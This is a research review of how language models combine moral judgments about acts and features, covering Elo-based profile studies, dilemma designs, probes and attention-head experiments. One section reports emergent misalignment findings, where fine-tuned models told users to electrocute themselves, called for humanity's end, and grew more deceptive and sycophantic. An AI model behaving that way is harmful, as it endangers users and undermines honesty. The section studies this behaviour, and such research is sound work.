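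Blame also affected the models' choices. Models without thinking mode gave Patient A the kidney 37 percent of the time when Patient B had known the risks, but only 13 percent when Patient B could not have known them. Some models also chose differently when the behavior had a different medical significance. Without thinking mode, Claude Haiku always chose at random for kidneys and lung cancer treatment, but it favored the non-smoker in 85 percent of hip replacement cases. In those cases, it was told that smoking complicates recovery from surgery, which is a reason to prefer the non-smoker even if blame should play no part.

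## Judging new combinations of familiar acts and features

A model that judges lying and repaying sensibly on their own must still combine the two judgments when one person does both. Psychologists have studied how people do this since the 1960s, and the competing rules they have proposed may also describe how models do it. The same problem arises when a single act has several features, such as being harmful, unavoidable and done for a relative.

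### Adding, averaging and the worst deed

Suppose a judge rates single acts from −10 (terrible) to 10 (heroic). Pulling a stranger from a burning car rates 8, helping a neighbor move rates 3, returning a lost wallet rates 2, and telling a small lie rates −2. Ana pulled a stranger from a burning car. Ben did the same and also returned a wallet. Eva also rescued someone, but told a small lie. Tom helped two neighbors move. Here is how four rules would rate them:

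| Rule | Ana (8) | Ben (8, 2) | Eva (8, −2) | Tom (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the acts | 8 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Average the acts | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Average them, weighting each act by its distance from 0 | 8 | 6.8 | 6 | 3 |
| Average them, then subtract a quarter of the gap between them | 8 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Comparing Ana with Ben distinguishes adding from averaging. The wallet raises Ben's rating if the judge adds, but lowers it under the other three rules. Eva and Tom tie under plain adding and plain averaging, but Eva rates higher if extreme acts get extra weight, and Tom rates higher if the worse act drags the rating down.

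In 1965, the psychologist Norman Anderson made a comparison like the one between Ana and Ben, using adjectives instead of acts. People liked a person described by two very favorable adjectives more than one described by the same two plus two mildly favorable ones, which adding can't explain. They also liked a person described by four very favorable adjectives more than one described by two, which plain averaging can't explain. Averaging can explain both results if it includes a neutral first impression. If that impression is 0 and counts as much as one act, a single act rated 8 gives (0 + 8) / 2 = 4, two such acts give 5.3, and acts rated 8 and 2 give 3.3. Another good act therefore raises the overall impression only if its rating is higher than the impression already formed.

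In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) had students rate pairs of wrongs, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbor's dog. Replacing one wrong with a milder one improved the rating less when the other wrong was serious, and 85 of the 100 students in the first experiment showed this pattern. If students had added or averaged the two wrongs with fixed weights, the improvement would have been the same whatever the other wrong was. The pattern remained when Birnbaum left out the two worst acts, and when he relabeled the scale to leave more room at the bottom.

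The formula he proposed is

rating = average of the two acts − *c* × (gap between them) / (their sum)

where *c* came out at about 2.5. (This version gives the two acts equal weight.) On a scale where 9 is the mildest, students had rated keeping a dime found in a phone booth at 8.79 and poisoning the dog at 1.95. Those average 5.37, but the formula gives the pair 3.78. Bawling out servants in public and playing on people's sympathies have a slightly lower average, 5.18, yet the formula gives them 4.89 because the two acts are about equally bad.

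Birnbaum's preferred explanation is that mild acts are more ambiguous. Registering at a hotel under a false name could be a joke or part of a fraud, while poisoning a dog is hard to interpret charitably. When someone has done both, the judge settles on an interpretation that fits both acts, which is closer to that of the serious one. Serious acts may instead simply get more weight because they are rarer or call for punishment, and his data couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

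His study also shows why a good overall fit is weak evidence for a rule. The additive rule's predictions correlated with the students' ratings at 0.94 and 0.95 in the two experiments, even though the rule was systematically wrong. Almost any rule that predicts worse ratings for worse acts will correlate that well.

These were pairs of wrongs. In 1974, Riskey and Birnbaum mixed good and bad deeds and found that the worst deed mostly determined the judgment and that good deeds made up for it only partly. Johnson and Ahn, in *Principles of moral accounting*, report four related patterns from nine studies, which they illustrate with littering:

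- Someone who litters and then picks up as much trash as they dropped gets less blame than someone who only litters, but still gets some.
- Picking up twice as much trash makes little further difference.
- Picking up trash after littering earns more credit than picking it up beforehand.
- A good act makes up for more when it repairs a similar kind of harm.

The last pattern means that people consider more than how good or bad each act is when they judge a combination. A gift to charity and a repayment might be rated equally good on their own, but the repayment does more to make up for Ana's lie about the car. Johnson and Ahn argue that people are mainly judging character. Someone who cleans up their own litter seems to regret it, whereas someone who picks up trash first and then litters may be using the good deed to excuse the littering.

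People also differ in how they weigh norms against consequences. In *Individual Differences in Information Integration During Moral Judgment*, Forsyth (1985) grouped participants by ethical outlook and had them judge someone who kept or broke a norm, with good or bad results. An unequally weighted average of these two factors fit the judgments of two groups, who gave little credit for keeping the norm if the result was extremely bad. There may therefore be no single human rule for a model to match.

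### Ten models judge people by two acts

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* applies this approach to language models. It first measures how a model ranks single acts, then how the same model ranks people who have each done two of them. In both steps, the model has to choose which of two people is morally better.

The 229 acts cover five areas: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. About two thirds come from published psychology studies, and the researchers added the other 80 to include more extreme cases. A language model labeled each act from −2 (extreme wrong) to +2 (extreme virtue). The median label from three human annotators matched the model's label for 207 of the acts. The researchers did not show the labels to the models being tested.

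The study turns choices into ratings with the Elo system, which chess organizations use to rank players. Every act starts at 1000. Before each comparison, the system computes the first act's chance of winning from the two current ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

The act's rating then changes by 32 × (result − expected score), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. When two new acts are compared, each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner's rating rises to 1016 and the loser's falls to 984. If the winner then beats an act rated 1100, it gains about 20 points because its expected score was only 0.38. Each act took part in about 15 comparisons per model.

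To build the two-act profiles, the researchers picked one act for each of the four non-neutral levels in each area, 20 in all. They then paired every two acts from different areas, which gave 160 profiles. Each model made 1,200 choices between these profiles, and the profiles got Elo ratings in the same way. The ten models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made 29,134 choices in total in May 2026.

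If a model rates a profile by adding its ratings of the profile's two acts, the sum of those ratings should predict the profile's rating. On average, the sums explained 73 percent of the variance in profile ratings, ranging from 56 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80 percent for Qwen3.5-Flash. The models' judgments of people are therefore related to their judgments of acts, but as Birnbaum's correlations show, this doesn't establish that the models add.

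Profile ratings departed from simple addition by being less spread out than the sums. Each extra point in the sum raised a profile's rating by only 0.86 points on average. The Elo procedure itself could cause some of this, so the researchers ran it with an artificial judge that took each model's single-act ratings as the true values, added them exactly, and always chose the higher total. The procedure returned a slope of 0.973 for this judge, compared with the 1 that a perfect procedure would return. Correcting for this shortfall raises the models' average slope from 0.862 to 0.889, and every model's slope remains below 1.

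The correction doesn't account for the possibility that a language model may choose less consistently between longer descriptions, because the artificial judge is always consistent. Elo ratings bunch together when the better option wins less reliably, so this inconsistency would also lower the slope. The study therefore treats the corrected figure as a description of the rating scales, not a direct measure of how the models combine acts.

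The more interesting departure is the difference in ratings between people like Eva and people like Tom. In one profile of Eva's type, the person pulled a stranger and an infant from a burning vehicle, and also had drinks with a colleague during work hours without the boss knowing. In one of Tom's type, the person enforced a rule and gave a homeless person a spare sandwich. The sums for the two types were nearly equal on average (2119.0 for Eva's and 2120.1 for Tom's), but Eva's type, which combines an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, rated 35 points higher (1098.4 versus 1063.4). The difference was positive in all ten models. Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much smaller model, showed a similar difference of 38 points.

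By the Elo formula, a 35-point lead means winning about 55 percent of the time, so the effect is consistent but small. The pattern was similar among the wrongs, where two minor wrongs outranked an extreme wrong with a minor virtue, although the sums there were less closely matched.

The direction of this result is a little surprising, because if the worst deed dominates, as Riskey and Birnbaum found for people, Tom should be rated above Eva. But the minor wrongs in this study were very minor, and drinking secretly at work may not be bad enough to lower a rescuer's rating much.

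### Whether extreme acts really count for more

The 35-point premium could also arise in a model that just adds the values of acts, if the single-act ratings understate how good the extreme acts are. Suppose the rescue's true value to the model is 10 but its rating is 8. Eva's true total is then 8 and Tom's is 6, so a model that adds will prefer Eva even though their totals are tied according to the ratings. This is plausible because when an act wins nearly all of its 15 comparisons, the results give little information about how much better it is than the others.

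The researchers anticipated part of this concern. When they dropped the profiles containing acts that had won all or lost all of their single-act comparisons, the premium rose to 42.6 points. An act that lost only once could still be underrated, though. They also replaced the straight-line relation between sums and profile ratings with a flexible curve, and the premium stayed at about 35 points. But the curve adjusts only the total, so it does not address possible errors in the values being added.

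A test of separability would avoid the problem because it needs only rankings. If a model adds the values of acts on any scale, whichever of two acts it judges better when paired with the sandwich should also be judged better when paired with the office drinks. The 160 profiles contain the combinations needed for this test, since every pair of areas has all 16 combinations of levels.

Another possible explanation is relevance. One of the "minor wrongs" is a college president singing a rival school's fight song at a pep rally. When single acts are compared, this ranks below nearly any good deed, so it gets a low rating. But a model that treats it as morally trivial may ignore it in a profile, so it doesn't reduce the credit given for the rescue. Other labels are debatable too. The "minor virtue" for sanctity is volunteering to treat highly contagious patients during a deadly epidemic, which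 many people would call heroic.

Each level in each area has only one act, so a few odd choices of act can affect many profiles. For example, authority had the highest average rating of the five areas in eight of the ten models across all 229 acts, but it fell to nearly last among the 20 acts used for profiles. The premium's margin of error (24.5 to 43.0 points) covers random variation in the models' choices, but not what would happen with 20 different acts. The premium remained when the researchers regrouped the profiles by the human labels, and when they left out the two acts whose labels people disagreed on.

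Twenty-five people also compared selected profiles. On five pairs where one profile had a much higher total, they agreed with the models' ranking 91 percent of the time. On five pairs like Eva and Tom, they agreed only 62 percent of the time, which isn't reliably different from an even split. All ten models ranked the same profile higher in each of those pairs, and the study concludes that the models are more uniform than people.

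That conclusion needs a caveat because it compares individual people's choices with rankings that summarize a model's 1,200 choices. Most participants also preferred the models' favorite in all five pairs. If a typical lead is about 35 points, a model asked directly might choose its favorite only slightly more than half the time. Asking each model about the same five pairs many times would give a fairer comparison.

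The evidence that the models resemble one another is stronger. For each model, the researchers calculated how far each profile's rating was from what its sum predicted. These differences correlated across models at 0.57 on average, so the models partly share whatever makes them depart from adding. They tended to rate profiles with an act of loyalty about 10 points higher than predicted and those with an act of care about 9 points lower, though this could again reflect the particular acts.

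The study's design also limits what can be concluded about Ana and Ben. Its question is who is the better person, and rescuing someone from a burning car is much stronger evidence of character than giving away a spare sandwich. A model could reasonably give heroism extra weight when judging people but not when judging conduct. The two acts in a profile are also unrelated and appear in random order, whereas a repayment is a response to the lie before it. The study used only one wording of the question, with no option to call two people equal.

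If every profile contains two acts, a test can't show whether a model adds or averages the acts' values. The average of two values is half their sum, so both rules rank the profiles in the same order. Distinguishing the rules requires comparing profiles with different numbers of acts, such as one with only a rescue and one with a rescue and a returned wallet.

### Averaging over chances

Gambles, unlike deeds, have a standard theory of how their parts should combine. Under expected utility theory, a gamble's value is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a model assigns 10 to one outcome and 0 to another, it should assign 7 to a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the first and a 30 percent chance of the second.

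*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested whether models value a gamble at the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by probability. The researchers had models choose between pairs of options, including gambles, and fitted a value, or utility, to each option so that the values predicted the choices. They then compared each gamble's fitted value with the weighted average for its outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models, including for uncertain events without stated probabilities.

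The result is evidence that those models value gambles in an orderly way, but not that they judge combinations of acts that way. Only one outcome of a gamble happens, so the outcomes can't affect each other. When Ana lies and then repays Ben, both acts happen, and the repayment matters partly because of the lie. A model could weight each outcome of a gamble exactly by its probability and still give heroic acts extra weight when judging several acts together.

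A small gap between the two values can also be misleading. Suppose a model always picks the first option it reads. If a tester shows every pair in both orders and averages the answers, the model will seem indifferent between all the options, so its utilities will all be equal and it will pass the test perfectly. The gap therefore means little unless the utilities are well spread out. Gambles with lopsided odds also make a better test than nearly even ones. A model that ignored probabilities and took the midpoint would value a 55 percent chance of 10 (and otherwise 0) at 5, close to the correct 5.5, but it would also value a 95 percent chance at 5, far from the correct 9.5.

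Some philosophers and economists also reject the standard for moral choices. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond argued that when two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, tossing a coin for it is better than simply giving it to one of them. If a kidney going to Ana and a kidney going to Ben are each worth 5, the formula gives the coin toss a value of 5 as well, so it can't rank the toss above simply choosing one of them. A model whose judgments fit Diamond's view of fairness would therefore fail the gamble test even if those judgments were coherent.

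Defenders of the formula can reply that the outcomes are described incompletely. "Ben gets the kidney after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Ben gets the kidney because the doctor likes him", and it can have a higher value. This reply preserves the formula but makes it harder to test, because a tester who can always redescribe the outcomes can explain away any failure. Settling on the descriptions before looking at the model's answers helps prevent this.

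### Combining features within one act

A judge also has to combine the features of a single act. Testers usually study this with a factorial design, varying two or more features independently and using every combination. Without all the combinations, they can only assume that a feature matters as much in one setting as in another, an assumption known as the additive fallacy.

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, built dilemmas of this kind, which are now mainly of historical interest because they tested only GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The dilemmas vary three features:

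- The harm is either a means to a good result or a side effect of pursuing it.
- The harm is either avoidable or would have happened anyway.
- The person either causes the harm or fails to prevent it.

This gives eight versions of each story. The researchers drew each version as a diagram of causes. In the "means" version, the act causes the harm, which causes the good result, while in the "side effect" version the act causes both separately. GPT-4 then filled in the details for 50 stories, producing 400 test items.

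The test used 10 of the stories, all involving mild harms. Both models and 100 people judged the act less permissible when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable. Whether the harm came from an action or a failure to act had no clear effect on any of their judgments.

These are average effects, and averages can hide how the features combine. Suppose two features interact, so that using harm as a means lowers a rating by 2 points when the harm is avoidable and by nothing when it isn't. The average effect is 1 point, the same as if the features simply added and using harm as a means lowered every rating by 1. A tester could check for interactions directly, since all eight versions are available, but the researchers' analysis of people's ratings estimated only a separate effect for each feature.

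The stories are also a weak point. GPT-4 could not reliably tell means from side effects when writing them, so the researchers had it write the two kinds separately and checked the results. Yet in one story meant to show harm as a means, an architect called Noor renovates a park, and closing it during the work inconveniences residents. The inconvenience does nothing to improve the park, so a judge could sensibly read it as a side effect. Unclear cases like this would make the measured effect smaller.

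An earlier study, *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), collected 62 moral dilemmas that psychologists had written by hand for published experiments. Experts recorded features of each dilemma, such as whether the harm was avoidable and whether it required physical force. Newer models agreed more with people overall, but weighted the features quite differently from people. A model's verdicts can therefore get closer to people's even if it doesn't combine features as people do, and this difference may show only in new combinations.

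Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule. In one, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers added one feature at a time. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the suffering vividly, or made the people at risk the decision-maker's family instead of strangers. They asked each question 60 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, to keep the instabilities described earlier from being mistaken for effects of the feature.

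Nearly every model became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on the models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the family version had the largest effect, at 12 points, followed by vivid suffering at 10.5 and stated benefits at 8. The models that agreed most with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift as people did. For example, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an older open model, agreed with people on only 35 percent of the original dilemmas, but for two of the three features, its shifts tracked people's better than most models' shifts did.

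Not all of these shifts are signs of good judgment. If vivid language adds no new facts, it arguably shouldn't change a careful judge's verdict, which would make that version an invariance test. Favoring one's family is more defensible, but philosophers disagree about how far it can justify breaking a rule.

The shift was about the same size in models that seldom broke rules as in models that often did. This resembles additivity, but a comparison of average shifts across models can't show whether two features would add up within one dilemma, and no version combined two features. The 108 dilemmas with all three versions would be a good starting point for such a test.

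A tester would have to decide what "adding up" means for probabilities, because they can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose a model breaks the rule 50 percent of the time in the original dilemma, 60 percent when its family is at risk, and 70 percent when the benefits are spelled out. Adding the shifts predicts 80 percent for both features together. But if the original figure were 85 percent, the same shifts would predict 115 percent. A common solution is to multiply odds. The risk to the family raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, and spelling out the benefits raises them from 1 to 2.33, so both together should raise them to 3.5, or 78 percent. Starting from 85 percent, the same multipliers give 95 percent. A tester who adds percentages could mistake the effect of the 100 percent limit for a real interaction between the features.

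### Finding the features first

In all these studies, the tester has already picked out the morally relevant features. A profile states only two acts, and a dilemma about hostages makes it obvious that lives are at stake. In ordinary life, someone judging a car sale has to notice the mention of faulty brakes in a long account of it. A model that fails to detect the fault can't give it any weight, however well it combines the features it does detect.

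Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to measure this step separately. They had six models read short moral scenarios and complete five tasks: list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each matters, reach an overall judgment, and say what further information would help. Members of the public did the same. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one for each task.

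The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published datasets. No model did significantly worse than the public on any task, and four did better at identifying the relevant features. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios based on unpublished stories. Morally loaded language was removed, and the relevant details were mixed with irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the public.

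The differences were modest. For identifying features, GPT-4o's result in the first experiment corresponds to its answer beating the public's about 58 percent of the time, and Claude's result in the second corresponds to about 41 percent. No model in the second experiment differed significantly from the public in combining reasons into an overall judgment. So when a model misjudges a long and messy case, a tester should check whether it listed the crucial detail before concluding that it combined the details badly.

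Burying the relevant details may not have caused the drop. The two experiments used different scenarios and different respondents, mostly of different nationalities, and the published scenarios may have been in the models' training data. A cleaner test would start with one set of new scenarios and add the irrelevant details and the loaded words separately.

The models were also compared with better answers than a typical member of the public would give. In the first experiment, four to six people answered each scenario and the researchers kept only the best answer, but they used each model's first answer. They chose the public's answers the same way in the second experiment. Raters may also have responded to style, since models and people write differently. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on any task, which might mean that these cases need no expertise or that the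 raters couldn't recognize it.

All six models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be better at this step. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* reports that leading models' rubrics captured most of the considerations in human-written ones, which suggests that newer models are better. But listing many considerations is easier than ranking them correctly. A model that lists the faulty brakes along with the car's color, the weather and Ben's commute has found the relevant feature but hasn't shown that it can tell which one matters. Minimal pairs of long stories would test this better, since the verdict should change with the brakes but not with the weather.

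## What training experiments and internal representations add

Even if a model blames the liar in every swapped pair, its verdicts alone can't show whether it learned a rule about deceivers or something narrower. Training experiments can help, because researchers choose which cases a model learns from and test it on others. Researchers can also run interpretability experiments, in which they read or alter the numbers inside a model while it produces a verdict. These come closer to the kind of explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

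### Training on some moral cases and testing on others

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized set of examples. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether fine-tuning on moral cases gives models an ability that carries over to new cases. In one task, models sorted short texts by which of the six values of Moral Foundations Theory was at stake: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity.

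The researchers trained BERT, a small early model, on 7,500 cases. When the texts were rules of thumb, BERT soon got nearly every training case right but did much worse on new ones. They then simplified the task to two categories and increased the training set from 1,000 cases to about 210,000. Accuracy on new cases didn't improve on one data set and barely improved on the other. On a comparison task of telling positive sentences from negative ones, more training data brought accuracy close to 100 percent.

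Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to moral language, in which sentences in the same category can have almost nothing in common. In their data, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both belong under authority. They argue that language models generalize by similarity of text, so a model will get a new moral case right only if it trained on a similar one.

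The labels may be part of the problem, though. Many people would classify the birthday party as care. If annotators apply the categories inconsistently, a model can memorize their labels but can't predict the labels of new examples well, however much data it gets.

The researchers also tested their explanation on two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, after training them to give moral judgments. For each test case, they ranked a sample of training cases by multiplying the similarity between the model's representations of the two cases by the probability it assigned to the training case's own judgment. In at least 97 percent of test cases, the model assigned a higher probability to judgments from the top half of this ranking, as answers to the test case, than to those from the bottom half.

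This evidence is weaker than it looks. A common judgment such as "it's wrong" is probable for almost any case, so it would raise a training case's ranking and also seem to fit the test case, even if the two cases had nothing in common. And a model that had learned a rule about deception might represent all lies similarly because the rule covers them all, so similar representations are compatible with having learned a rule.

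A later method teaches models to work through intermediate steps. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, used a data set of chatbot replies that people had marked "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". If a reply praised Ana for telling Ben that the brakes were fine, the steps would go roughly like this:

1. Action: Ana gave Ben a false assurance.
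2. Consequence: Ben may crash.
3. Values: the assurance violates care and fairness.
4. Attitude: the reply approves of it, so the verdict is "disagree".

A DeepSeek model was given the correct answers to a set of cases and wrote explanations of this kind for them. Three small models trained on these explanations judged 69 to 77 percent of new replies correctly, compared with 63 to 67 percent for models trained on ordinary step-by-step explanations. Models trained on answers alone often did worse than random guessing, so there may have been a problem with that setup.

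The researchers also checked whether the models used the values they wrote down. They stopped a model just before its verdict, replaced the values it had inferred with the correct ones, and let it finish. Accuracy rose every time, which is good evidence that the written values affect the verdict. But accuracy still depended on how often a value appeared in training. The models did well on care, which made up about 40 percent of the training cases, and poorly on sanctity, which was much rarer, although the steps are the same for both.

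All the test cases came from the same data set as the training cases, so the models may have learned, in part, how the annotators used the three labels. The DeepSeek model agreed with the annotators only 46.6 percent of the time when asked directly. Neither study held out a particular combination from training, such as a lie followed by a repayment, so both resemble SCAN's random split more than its harder tests.

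### When narrow training spreads

Training a model on one kind of bad conduct can make it behave badly in different ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original finding, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on nothing but insecure computer code, and it started telling users to electrocute themselves and calling for the end of humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). So the code alone doesn't explain the change, and what the code implies about its author seems to matter.

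The spread is certainly wide, but it would be systematic only if a lesson about one act carried over to acts with a related structure. For example, a model that had learned to deceive car buyers would also deceive house buyers, and would deceive Ana as readily as Ben. Advice to electrocute yourself has no such relation to insecure code, since it is neither a narrower kind of insecure code nor a rearrangement of its parts.

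The spread is also uneven. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on questions outside the subject of the training data. They express each change as a share of the room a model had left to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50 percent of its answers before training and 70 percent afterward, its shift is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

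Earlier studies usually reported a single misalignment rate, often from eight questions. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those eight questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the two models' shifts differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Many of these models probably had a rate of zero, so part of the problem is that the eight questions don't detect many of the shifts. For example, the models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero but an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. The researchers trained each combination of model and data set only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

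Narrow training can affect answers to some questions more than others, but this variation can be partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity while the models read each test question, before any narrow training. This activity predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions in how harmful the answers became after training.

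One leading explanation is that narrow training strengthens a persona the model could already adopt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated kinds of training data drew on the same small set of internal patterns, which existed before fine-tuning. Blocking those patterns during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment without any training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four models by strengthening or weakening individual patterns, such as those related to sarcasm or manipulation. They also found that artificial questions and answers reliably caused misalignment, while the human-written documents with the same content did not.

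Training on harmless falsehoods can have the same effect. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. As the mathematics answers in the training data went from slightly wrong to absurd, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent to over 60 percent.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events in two ways. Some training data came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. Other data described a world in which the falsehood was true. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and the model seemed to accept those falsehoods more fully. They conclude that the harm comes from training a model to assert what it still represents as false. This in effect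 trains it to lie, and the traits that rose most in the first experiment were dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism.

If the persona account is right, the spread follows associations between character traits. In stories, people who lie often do other bad things, so a model that starts to write like a liar may also start to write like a cruel person, even though cruelty isn't a kind of lying. The results are therefore poor evidence that models extend moral lessons along the relations that matter for systematicity.

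These studies also mostly concern how models behave, and a model that has started to lie might still condemn lying when asked. A more direct experiment would train a model to excuse lies in car sales, then ask for its verdicts on lies in house sales, on the same car-sale lies with buyer and seller swapped, and on unrelated acts of cruelty. If the verdicts on cruelty softened as much as those on the other lies, the training would have had a broad effect, but that would not be evidence of systematic generalization.

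### Linear probes and directions

A linear probe tests whether certain information is in the list of numbers that represents a text at one stage, or layer, of a model's processing. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and checks whether the total is above a threshold. Training sets the weights so that, for example, texts about lying score high and neutral texts score low.

Suppose a model used only two numbers to represent each sentence, with *Ana lied to Ben* as (3, 1) and *Ana spoke to Ben* as (1, 2). A probe with weights 2 and −1 gives the first sentence a score of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and the second a score of 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. We can draw the weights (2, −1) as an arrow, which researchers call a direction. Moving a text's representation along this direction raises the probe's score for lying.

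*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used directions to test whether a model represents a dilemma between two values using its representations of those values. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small model without dialogue training, whose internal representations are lists of 2,048 numbers. Reblitz-Richardson first trained a probe for each of the six moral foundations on 32 pairs of moral and neutral sentences. Another 15 probes covered dilemmas, one for each pair of foundations. In a dilemma between care and authority, for example, a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller.

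Any two value directions define a plane, which contains every weighted sum of the two. If a dilemma's direction has length 1, its score is the squared length of its projection onto the plane of its two values. A score of 1 would mean that the dilemma direction is a weighted sum of the two value directions, and a score of 0 that it is perpendicular to both.

The average score was 0.118, compared with 0.044 on planes for pairs of values that the dilemma didn't involve and about 0.001 for a random direction. These scores come from the best layer for each dilemma, but averaging over all layers gives a similar contrast, 0.091 against 0.039. So the dilemma directions do reflect the values in their dilemmas, but only slightly.

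It's unclear what the remaining 88 percent represents. The paper suggests that some of it reflects the conflict itself and some reflects writing style, since the dilemmas are short stories and the single-value sentences are plain statements. Small samples probably lower the score too, because they make directions imprecise. Twelve percent is not so low compared with the overlap between separate estimates of the same value's direction. When Reblitz-Richardson estimated the six value directions again from a different set of texts, using a larger model, each new direction overlapped with the old one for the same value by less than 5 percent on the same squared measure.

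The dilemma probes averaged 94 percent accuracy, but there were only about four test examples per dilemma, and each probe's score is from the best of 16 layers. A high score shows little more than that the dilemmas are easy to detect.

Reblitz-Richardson also found that the two values contributed about equally to most dilemma directions, and concluded that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". The probes can't establish this, because they learned to distinguish dilemmas from neutral texts, and both values help with that regardless of which one the model's verdict would favor. Testing whether the representation already includes a judgment would require a probe trained on the model's verdicts.

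### Parts of a model that change its answers

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To find out what affects an answer, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) does this in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

They first had a model complete "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" and recorded how strongly it favored words like "right" over words like "wrong". Then they ran the sentence again, but replaced the output of one attention head with its output for "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally". If the answer moved toward approval, that head contributed to the difference between the two verdicts. After repeating this for every head, they picked ten in each model that seemed to specialize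 in moral judgment.

But a head could be responding to the moral subject of a prompt like this, its request for an evaluation, or the word "morally". To separate these possibilities, the researchers tested the heads on 227 new minimal pairs, which five people had checked. Some pairs were about morality. Others were about prudence, manners (such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party), taste or evidence. A third group described things without judging anyone's conduct. Each pair appeared with and without "morally".

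| What the heads might respond to | What the heads should then do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Carry more of the effect for moral pairs than for pairs about other norms | No: the ratio was 1.00 with "morally" and 0.90 without it |
| Evaluation by any norm | Carry the same share for every norm, and less where nobody's conduct is judged | Partly: the shares were about equal across norms, but the heads also responded to good and bad luck |
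| The word "morally" | Carry little once the word is gone | No: they still carried four to five times the share of ten random heads |

The models therefore seem to use the same heads to judge a theft and a rude remark. When the word "morally" was left out, these heads were just as involved in distinguishing winning a raffle from losing one, so they may track whether something good or bad is going on with a person. They also matter beyond these short phrases. On 400 one-sentence scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, removing them erased 37 to 39 percent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while removing ten random heads erased only 1 to 3 percent.

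Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are recurring patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's internal numbers. The features that seemed to separate moral from neutral prompts responded mainly to the word "morally". They were 70 to 99 percent as active for phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for real moral cases, and were nearly inactive when the word was missing. Without these controls, a researcher could easily have mistaken them for the model's moral concepts.

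The heads' role also depends on how the model gives its verdict. When the models had to choose between two options labeled A and B, only six or seven of the 14 were affected more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets. An explanation of a model's ratings may therefore not explain its forced choices. All these results come from models completing raw text, so they may not hold for an assistant answering in conversation.

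### Readable information and used information

The study also shows that a model may not use information everywhere it can be read. Given the output of the ten heads, a simple classifier was 83 percent accurate at identifying which of the five standards (morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence) a phrase involved, compared with 20 percent for guessing. It did equally well with ten random heads. The information seems to be spread throughout the model, so finding it in particular heads is little evidence of what those heads do.

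In seven of the eight models tested this way, removing the direction for moral words weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by only 2 to 11 percent, and weakened other preferences less or not at all. The models may use this information more than the small effect suggests, since they may also store it elsewhere. But the result rules out the simple explanation that a model looks up whether a matter is moral and bases its verdict mainly on that.

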